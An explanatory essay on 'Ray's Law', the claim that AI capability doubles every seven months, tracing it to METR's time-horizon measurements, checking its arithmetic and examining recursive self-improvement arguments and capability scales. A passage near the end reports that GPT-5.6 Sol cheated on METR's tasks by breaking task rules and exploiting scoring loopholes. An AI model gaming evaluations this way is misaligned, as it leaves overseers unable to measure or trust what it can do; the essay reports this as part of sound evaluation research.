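# Ray's Law: the claim that AI capability doubles every seven months, and whether self-improving agents could keep up that pace

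## The claim called Ray's Law and the argument for its continuing

Ray's Law is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities double every seven months. R "Ray" Wang, a technology analyst who founded the advisory firm Constellation Research, published it in a blog post on 28 April 2025. The name copies Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a microchip doubles at a regular interval. The seven-month figure matches a measurement that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had released the month before.

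If AI capability doubles every seven months, AI systems six years from now would be more than a thousand times as capable as today's, though it is not settled what "capable" means. Whether the pace can last depends partly on AI itself, because systems that help build better ones could sustain progress or speed it up.

### What Wang published

Constellation Research's *Ray's Law* (2025) is a very short post with one chart. Wang begins by saying that Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years. He then states his own law in one sentence and projects from it an increase of 1500% in two years and "10,0000%" (sic) in six. He credits David Giambruno with codifying the law but doesn't explain what that involved. The rest of the post advises technology leaders to think geometrically instead of linearly, and also offers advice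 to investors.

The history is slightly off. According to PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI*, Moore's figure in 1965 was a doubling every year, and he changed it to every two years in 1975. The error does little harm to the comparison, but Moore could correct his rate because anyone could check it by counting the components on a chip, and Wang has no such measure.

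Wang does not define a measurable quantity that doubles. He calls it "intelligence" in his title, "capabilities" in the sentence that states the law and "intelligence capability" in the six-year projection. He names no test, models or data. He also gives no success rate. A system that finishes an hour-long job half the time is much less useful than one that finishes it 99 times in 100, and performance at those two standards may not improve at the same rate. He proposes no mechanism either, so readers cannot tell what would make the doubling stop.

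Wang's full report, Constellation Research's *Ray's Law on AI Intelligence* (2025), went on sale that July for $2,350. Only its summary is public, and the summary contains neither the seven-month figure nor a method. In August Wang repeated the figure in Constellation Research's *Here Come the AI Exponentials* (2025), again without a source, and forecast that the first one-person company with $1 billion in annual recurring revenue would arrive within five years.

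### Doubling times, and the post's arithmetic

A doubling time is the time in which a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate becomes twice as large. One formula then gives the growth over any period:

growth factor = 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

If a quantity doubles every seven months, it doubles 24/7, or about 3.43, times in two years. It grows to 2^3.43, or about 10.77, times its starting size, an increase of about 977%. Wang gives the increase as 1500%, which means growing to 16 times the starting size. That would take four doublings in 24 months, or one every six months.

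At one doubling every seven months, capability would double about 10.3 times in six years. It would grow by a factor of about 1,250, an increase of roughly 125,000%. Wang's "10,0000%" has either an extra zero or a misplaced comma. If he meant 10,000%, he was too low by a factor of about twelve, while 100,000% would be close enough for a round number. But his two-year figure assumes a doubling every six months, which would give a factor of 4,096 after six years, so his two projections are inconsistent on either reading.

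Wang gives the shorter doubling time in an undated Fox Business television clip, *AI market explodes*, where he says that AI intelligence is doubling every six months. The two-year projection may have come from that version of the law, but this is a guess.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | After six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months (Moore, 1975) | 1.4× | 2× | 8× |
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | 2× | 4× | 64× |
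| 7 months (Ray's Law) | 3.3× | 10.8× | about 1,250× |
| 6 months (Wang on Fox Business) | 4× | 16× | 4,096× |

None of this refutes the seven-month claim, which doesn't depend on Wang's multiplication. But it does show how a small error in a doubling time grows. An error of one month, which would be hard to detect in a few years of noisy data, becomes more than a threefold difference after six years.

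### Where the seven months probably came from

According to IEEE Spectrum, METR timed people on a set of tasks, then found how long a task each AI model could complete with a fixed reliability, such as 50%. That length had doubled about every seven months. Shimabukuro (2026), in a review of such growth figures, dates the result to March 2025. METR's chart of it became an obsession for AI researchers and Wall Street investors, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*.

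So the number was already circulating when Wang wrote, and METR is the likely source. No known statement by Wang or Giambruno confirms this, and none of Wang's public texts on the law mentions METR.

Wang was also not the first to go from "length of task" to "capabilities". In March 2025 Dharmesh (2025), a newsletter writer, had already written in *Moore's Law for AI agents* that "the capabilities of AI (and agents)" were doubling every seven months. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a code editor and a terminal.) The same step now appears in academic writing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) says that the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete doubles every seven months, and a few lines later says that "AI capabilities" do. It correctly calculates that this rate would mean growth of more than threefold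 in a year, about tenfold in two years and over a thousandfold in six. AI Digest, a site that explains AI research to general readers, refers to the length of coding tasks rather than to capabilities.

Ray's Law adds no evidence of its own, so the case for it has to come from other people's measurements. If METR is the source, the law restates METR's finding without the unit of measurement. Otherwise, it has no published evidence behind it.

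### Constant growth and accelerating growth

Ray's Law describes exponential growth at a constant rate of about 10.4% a month, so the absolute gains keep getting larger. Exponential growth can also be slow, as in the example from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) of a savings account earning 1% interest. Doubling every seven months is striking because of how fast it is and the possibility that it could continue.

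Ray's Law is not named after Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns (1999) holds that the rate of technological change itself tends to rise exponentially, so that doubling times shrink. Wang's law covers only AI and gives it a fixed doubling time.

An older argument, which goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (not the Ray of Ray's Law), holds that doubling times might shrink once machines do the research. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) includes a compact version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Suppose that every two years of research work double the speed of computers, and that the computers do this work themselves. After the first doubling, they get through two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. The series (2 + 1 + ½ + …) adds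 up to four years, after which speed would be infinite. If the first doubling takes seven months instead, the total is fourteen months.

No physical machine will reach infinite capability, and growth can accelerate without implying that one would. If the first doubling took seven months, the second 7/2 months, the third 7/3, the fourth 7/4, and so on, the total time would increase without limit, so capability would be finite on every date.

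Growth can also speed up in a single step, from one constant rate to a faster one. The economist Robin Hanson, whose figures appear in the same essay, estimates that the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it. He suggests that if superhuman machines caused a comparable jump, the doubling time would fall to a month or possibly a week. So "AI will speed up AI progress" could mean either a one-off jump or a doubling time that keeps shrinking, and evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

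### The argument that the pace will hold

Wang states only a rate. The idea that AI systems will themselves maintain it appears, together with the name "Ray's Law", in Allison and Herzog's (2025) journal article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret and technologies that help others detect it. The doubling time for the bomb-enabling technologies is 36 months in the slowest of three scenarios and 25 months in the middle one. The fastest scenario, "Transformative AI", takes its seven-month doubling time from Ray's Law. In that scenario, agents improve successive models and automated experimenters expand training sets, and these advances "sustain or even accelerate this pace".

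An automated experimenter is an agent that proposes experiments, runs them and records the results with little human help. A training set is the data a model learns from.

This is very weak evidence, and Allison and Herzog don't offer it as evidence. They call the scenario the upper bound of current uncertainty. They write that "some capabilities" double every seven months, which is more careful than Wang's wording. Their reference list includes neither Wang nor METR. In an endnote, they point to signs that language models are approaching diminishing returns.

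The seven-month doubling doesn't last long in their model, either. The index of bomb-enabling technology starts at 20 and is capped at 120 to represent physical limits such as the throughput of materials. Growth at the rate of Ray's Law would reach 120 in about 18 months. But the cap slows growth from the start, so even the first doubling takes about nine months, and the index is near 105 after three years.

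Still, the passage contains the outline of an argument that many people find plausible. Written out in full, with the steps that it leaves implicit, it has five premises:

1. There is a scale of AI capability on which "doubling" means something.
2. On that scale, AI capability has doubled about every seven months.
3. Agents can improve successor models.
4. Automated experimenters can enlarge training sets.
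5. These gains outrun the rising difficulty of further progress.

Therefore AI systems can sustain the seven-month pace, or raise it.

The premises about agents and automated experimenters come from Allison and Herzog, and those about scale and rate come from Ray's Law. The fifth premise is never stated, but the phrase "sustain or even accelerate" makes no sense without it.

Allison and Herzog's own scenarios show why a scale is needed. Their 25-month doubling time reflects Moore's law and the gap between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025, so they treat the step from GPT-4 to o3 as one doubling. At the rate of Ray's Law, capability would double more than three and a half times in those 25 months, a nearly twelvefold gain. The two rates can both be right if they describe different quantities, but nobody can tell whether they do without a unit of capability.

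Even if someone finds a good scale and the seven-month rate is correct for the past, it would only describe progress under particular conditions. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the computing used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. The historical pace therefore came with enormous growth in inputs, mostly before agents could contribute much. If the growth in computing slows, agents would have to make up the difference just to maintain that pace.

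The premise about training sets is meant to remove a specific limit on progress. In Allison and Herzog's middle scenario, each new model brings gains, but returns diminish as developers exhaust the existing stock of training material. Experiments can add results that nobody has written down before. If models can learn from such results in quantity, the supply of human writing no longer sets the limit, but results that are mostly noise or repeat what the models already know would enlarge the training set without improving the models much.

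I would expect most of the disagreement to settle on difficulty.

The argument is most vulnerable to the possibility that progress gets harder over time. Solomonoff's version assumes that every doubling takes the same two years of work. The simplest model in Kurzweil's *Singularity is Near Appendix* also makes no allowance for later discoveries being harder to find than earlier ones. In that model, knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, and computing power rises in line with knowledge. Kurzweil considers this conservative, because innovations multiply one another's effects.

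A toy example shows how much the pace depends on how quickly the work needed for each doubling grows. Suppose that agents do all the research and that their output doubles whenever capability doubles. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the doubling times are 7 months, 10.5, 15.75, and so on. Progress slows down even though the agents improve their successors and do more research than ever. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as much work as the last, the doubling times are 7 months, 5.25, 3.9, and so on, and progress accelerates.

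## The seven-month doubling time, how it was measured and whether it has held

The seven-month doubling time fit METR's data from 2019 to early 2025 well, but progress has been faster since then. METR's results from early 2025 to early 2026 imply a doubling every three or four months, and press accounts of its November 2026 update put the figure at 3.6 months. The results have also become harder to trust, because the strongest models now finish most of the tasks METR used before that update.

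The doubling time refers to a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, unless another rate is given. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

### Timing people and running models

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put together 170 tasks for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour problems in machine-learning engineering. Kwa and colleagues added 66 new tasks, single steps that take people 1 to 30 seconds, so that they could also measure models from before 2023.

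In one of the shortest tasks, the model must identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to write custom code for a graphics processor so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. Software scores every task.

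METR then paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks, and timed them. They had about five years of experience on average, and made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR rates the task at two hours. Failed attempts don't count towards the length. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 HCAST tasks that had no human time.

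These people were skilled but new to each problem. In a side experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained it. An hour on METR's scale is therefore an hour of work for a capable newcomer, and someone who knows the code might need only a few minutes. This matters a lot for what a given horizon means in practice, but less for the doubling time, unless the gap between newcomers and insiders changes with task length.

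Each AI model, working as an agent, attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues scored each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with a continuous score, they set the pass mark at a human level. On RE-Bench, for example, a model passed if it reached the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

### One model worked through

Models fail more often as tasks get longer. To turn a model's passes and failures into one number, METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The formula is equivalent to:

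probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely. It also gives less weight to tasks that come in families of similar ones, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

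Take Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which has a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. The models in the original paper reached 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. A ratio of five would make β about 0.86, and the curve then gives these values:

| Task length (human time) | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
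| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 90 minutes | 41% |
| 3 hours | 28% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

The model's actual results were much less smooth. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours and on none at tasks of two to four hours. Those results alone might suggest a horizon near two hours. The logistic curve can't drop that suddenly, so it runs too low in the first range and too high in the second, and it crosses 50% at about an hour. Because each range has so few tasks, a few unusual ones can change a model's horizon substantially.

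A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so it doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it keeps its current estimates, gives GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

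People also mistake the horizon for the time a model can work unattended. METR (2026) corrected this in a January note by one of the paper's main authors. The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and an agent that completes a two-hour task is typically several times faster.

### The line and its slope

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. Steady doubling produces a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

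The first and last models in the original data give a rough check on the doubling time. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. That is a 3,300-fold increase, or about 11.7 doublings in a little over six years, which is one every 193 days. Kwa and colleagues used all the frontier models and found a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, which is slightly shorter than seven months (about 213 days).

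METR's researchers trust this slope more than any single horizon. If they happened to pick easy one-hour tasks, every model would look better than it should, and the line would move up without getting steeper. An outside reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports their view. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks nobody had completed, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

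ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias in the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are. Recent models would then have longer horizons than the chart shows, and the true doubling time would be shorter.

METR also fitted different curves to the data up to March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which is the shape that Yudkowsky's example of ever-faster doublings produces. But o3 already lay well above the long-run trend line, and Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend might have sped up in 2024.

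### What METR has measured since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and measured 14 models again. The first six rows of the table come from that release. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from METR's notes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, and R&D World relays the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information.

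| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 minutes | 1.6–7.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
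| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026, when METR added it | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on the scoring | 13–11,400 hours for the 71-hour figure |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week, on a newer set of tasks | – |

These rows don't all use the same method. METR corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, so the first six values come from before the correction and the next three from after it. The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from a different set of tasks.

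METR also cautions against treating its page as a complete record of the most capable systems. After its update of 8 May 2026, the page still had no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

### The answer depends on where the line starts

Along with the new tasks, METR published doubling times for three different periods:

| Models released | Old tasks (170) | New tasks (228) | Growth per year at the new rate |
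|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17× |

People can cite the top row to defend the seven-month figure or the bottom row to argue that progress has exploded. The top row averages over a slow period and a fast one. It also involves little testing of early models on the new tasks, because METR reused its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning them.

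Much of the difference between the lower rows comes from 2023. The March and November versions of GPT-4 have nearly the same horizon, so METR's measurements show almost no progress for those eight months. Starting the trend line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out that flat stretch, but it also leaves few models to measure the trend with. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and early 2025, and they had low confidence in a trend based on those alone.

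The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. On the new set, the time horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% lower than before, while GPT-5's was 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Before the new set, it had seen nothing unusual. In November 2025, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called this an on-trend improvement on GPT-5.

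Even so, seven months, or about 213 days, is hard to reconcile with the data since 2023. The 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days on the new tasks, and was 129 to 211 days on the old ones. These intervals account for variation in which tasks were sampled, so the faster rate is unlikely to be due only to METR's choice of tasks.

Other estimates from the same period are close to four months. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. In its January note on limitations, METR said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out, which works out to one doubling about every three and a half months.

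These yearly figures look like a doubling time that keeps shrinking, but a single jump to a faster rate around 2024 could produce much the same numbers. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January release, favours something like a temporary jump. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 110 days, and expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. This is because developers had been quickly raising their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, and that training's share of all computing can't keep growing so fast once it is sizable.

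### The correction of March 2026

METR fitted its curves with regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme shapes, and this made all of them slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the horizon came out too long. For weak models, the horizon tended to come out too short.

METR fixed this on 3 March 2026. The change cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones, according to a note on its modelling that METR published later that month (METR, 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling. Models had gone through seven or eight doublings since early 2024, so the correction adds only a few days to the doubling time.

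The note also reports other reasonable analyses of the same results, and some of them change the horizon more than the correction did. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes by the standard method. If METR changes the data so that the model passes every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon falls to 9 hours, even though the model's record has improved. The model sometimes fails very easy tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

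About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, Opus 4.6's time horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on the public RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the RE-Bench ones. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the result.

Errors in the human times are another problem, especially for the longest tasks. The tasks with the longest estimated times tend to be ones whose times are too high, which makes the best models look better than they are. METR tried to estimate the size of the effect by adding more noise, seeing how the horizons changed and working backwards. For Opus 4.6 the method gives 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR warns against taking the figure too seriously.

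### Ray's Law as a forecast

Wang published Ray's Law in April 2025. If it is a claim about time horizons, it can be tested against later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, so doubling every seven months would give about 3.3 hours by February 2026. On METR's revised figures, GPT-5 had already passed that in August 2025. Opus 4.6's measured horizon in February 2026 was about 12 hours.

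The two Claude models came out 346 days apart. In that time, the time horizon grew from 60 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days. The earlier value comes from before METR's correction and the later one from after it, but if the correction moved Claude 3.7 Sonnet's value by 10% in either direction, the doubling time would change by only about four days.

The starting point matters more. OpenAI released o3 twelve days before Wang's post, and its horizon was 121 minutes, twice that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Starting from o3 is a fairer test of a law published at the end of April. Doubling every seven months from there would give a horizon of about 5.3 hours in February 2026. The measured horizon was 12 hours, which implies a doubling every 115 days.

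This table repeats both calculations with METR's alternative estimates for Opus 4.6. The two older models keep their January values because METR found that these adjustments generally changed earlier models' 50% horizons much less.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon | Doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Doubling time from o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min | 97 days | 115 days |
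| All tasks under 15 minutes passed | 9 h | 109 days | 137 days |
| Adjusted for errors in task length | 7 h 38 min | 118 days | 154 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 122 days | 161 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min | 143 days | 210 days |

Nine of the ten doubling times are clearly shorter than seven months. The other is almost exactly seven months, so someone who starts from o3 and accepts the lowest estimate could still say that Ray's Law was right in its first year. I don't think that is the best reading, because it requires every doubtful choice to go the same way, but it does show how heavily a comparison between two models depends on the second one.

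Claude Mythos Preview's result weakens the case that time horizons have kept doubling every seven months since o3. At that pace, they would have reached about seven hours by May 2026, when METR added the model to its page, but the low end of METR's interval for the model is 8.5 hours.

### Why the series became hard to read

METR had few tasks that could challenge these models. In the January set, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. According to Metavert, relaying a report by The Decoder, only five tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30.

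METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply that its success rate falls very slowly as tasks get longer, with a slope (β) of about 0.6. At that slope, the model would still succeed 37% of the time on a 30-hour task. So METR had no tasks long enough to show where the model mostly fails, and the 50% point depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) called the new task set "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February, within weeks of releasing it. In May it added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

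The estimated lengths of the long tasks are rough. When METR checked its researchers' estimates against successful human attempts, about 80% were within a factor of four of the actual time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes a task that its author wrote in an easy and a hard version. METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard one at 10.

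Timing more people would help, but it gets expensive. Two successful attempts at each of twenty 40-hour tasks would take 1,600 hours of skilled work, and up to twice that if half of all attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in the original study. The original study needed 2,529 hours in total. If horizons double every four months, METR would also have to double the length of its longest tasks every four months.

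Longer tasks alone won't fix the problem of models cheating, which means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole to pass. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had run with the same basic agent software. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this is about level with Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

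Counting the same attempts as successes gives an estimate of more than 270 hours. R&D World reports that discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but they include attempts at some of METR's most informative tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

The highest of the three is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings, or 32 months of progress at the pace of Ray's Law. The whole difference depends on how METR scores the cheating. Neither extreme seems right. The model might have succeeded honestly on some of the attempts that METR counted as failures if it had not taken the shortcut, and exploiting a loophole in the scoring is weak evidence that it could have done the work.

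### The longer tasks of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update adds more open-ended tasks and others that would take people far longer than those in the old set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The human completion times for the longer tasks are estimates.

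Faisal, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is another estimate near four months. At about 110 days, it is slower than METR's January figure for models since 2024 but nearly twice as fast as Ray's Law. The figure shows no obvious sign of the slowdown expected in *METR Time Horizons*, but METR changed the tasks in between, so a modest change of pace would be hard to see.

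Both news accounts describe four months as the rate on METR's original chart. The rate in the 2025 paper was seven.

If a work week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra is far ahead of the law, because seven-month doubling from o3 would have reached only about ten hours by September 2026. Kwa and colleagues' full trend put a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029. Starting from 40 hours in September 2026, the horizon would reach that length in about April 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and in November 2027 if it doubled every seven. The 2027 dates are only a rough guide because they depend on a second-hand figure for one model.

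METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) separately examines how much of the company's faster progress is due to AI itself. Time horizons cannot show this because they measure what models can do, regardless of who or what improved them.

The faster rate also comes mostly from work that software can check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, but not on a fourth that recent training had not focused on. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon on real work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's chart suggests. In its November tests, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is harder for software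 to check, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

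## Whether capability in general can be said to double

Ray's Law requires a scale on which one AI system can have twice the capability of another, and nobody has such a scale for AI in general. One system may be able to complete tasks twice as long as another can, but that is much narrower than having twice the capability.

### What "twice as much" requires

"Twice as much" only has a meaning on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. A scale with equal steps but no true zero is an interval scale. Celsius is an interval scale because its zero is only the freezing point of water. Differences between Celsius temperatures are meaningful, but water at 20°C isn't twice as hot as water at 10°C. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so 200 kelvin is twice 100. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) applies this distinction to measures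 of AI.

Transistor counts and task lengths are both on ratio scales. A two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task, whether the times are given in minutes or days.

A percentage score also has a true zero, but it measures the share of correct answers rather than ability. Suppose one student gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four. The first has 50% more correct answers, but that hardly makes her 50% better at maths. Her odds of answering correctly are 3 to 2 and his are 2 to 3, so by odds she is 2.25 times as good. Both calculations are correct, and a different set of questions would change both results. A score above 50% also can't double, because the maximum is 100%.

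The same caution applies to any number attached to ability. A model with "ability 1.8" is not necessarily twice as able as one with 0.9. A measurement textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab says that such comparisons are trustworthy only if the relation between the models themselves matches the relation between the numbers.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. No single test can therefore compare GPT-4 with the models of 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) allows such comparisons by combining many tests, 41 in Epoch AI's current overview, into one score per model.

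Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They started with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and assumed that each score follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty, 73% when its capability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. A program then looks for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap to link the easy tests to the hard ones.

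The formula depends on C and D only through the difference between them. If Ho and colleagues added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the predicted scores would stay the same. They could also stretch the scale and adjust α to compensate. The data therefore can't determine the scale's zero or the size of its unit, so somebody has to choose both.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its α to one. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, or 1.66 times as much. Epoch AI's published index rescales these results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. GPT-4 then gets about 126, which makes GPT-5 1.19 times as capable. Subtracting 125 from every published score would make GPT-5 21 times as capable. None of these ratios is more correct than the others, and Epoch AI calls absolute ECI values "meaningless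 by themselves".

Epoch AI does claim that the steps are equal, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis disputes this too, because the size of each step depends on the assumed S-curve and on that curve having the same basic shape for every benchmark. He compares the index to IQ, where the bell curve imposed on the results determines how far apart two people's scores are.

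Some evidence supports him. Ho and colleagues estimated that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though the earlier jump had impressed many people more. They thought the mismatch might be due to their sparse data on early models, or to the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which made the change feel gradual.

### A straight line and an exponential from the same progress

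The best available score on the index has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a rise of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards.

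The table sets the index beside METR's 50% time horizons for the same models.

| Model | Release | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | about 12 hours |

From the first row to the last, the index rises by 23% and the horizon grows about 200-fold. A chart of the index suggests steady improvement, and a chart of the horizon suggests an explosion, but adding points on one corresponds to multiplying on the other. Ho and colleagues fitted the relationship as:

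time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When Epoch AI launched the index, it gave a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 7.5 months at 8 points a year, which is close to Ray's Law, and every 4.3 months at 14 points a year. The rule isn't exact. In the table, one doubling takes just under four points on average, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every three months.

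METR's own data contain the same pattern. According to Lewis, a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points of METR's tasks that it completes. A model that went from completing 50% of the tasks to 62% would have roughly quadrupled its horizon.

He suggests that this happens because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them, from seconds for a familiar sum to weeks for a question from a graduate course. If so, an AI system that improves by equal steps will complete tasks whose human times multiply at each step. The exponential would then partly reflect how long people take, but the hours of work that AI can complete, which are what employers pay for, would still grow exponentially.

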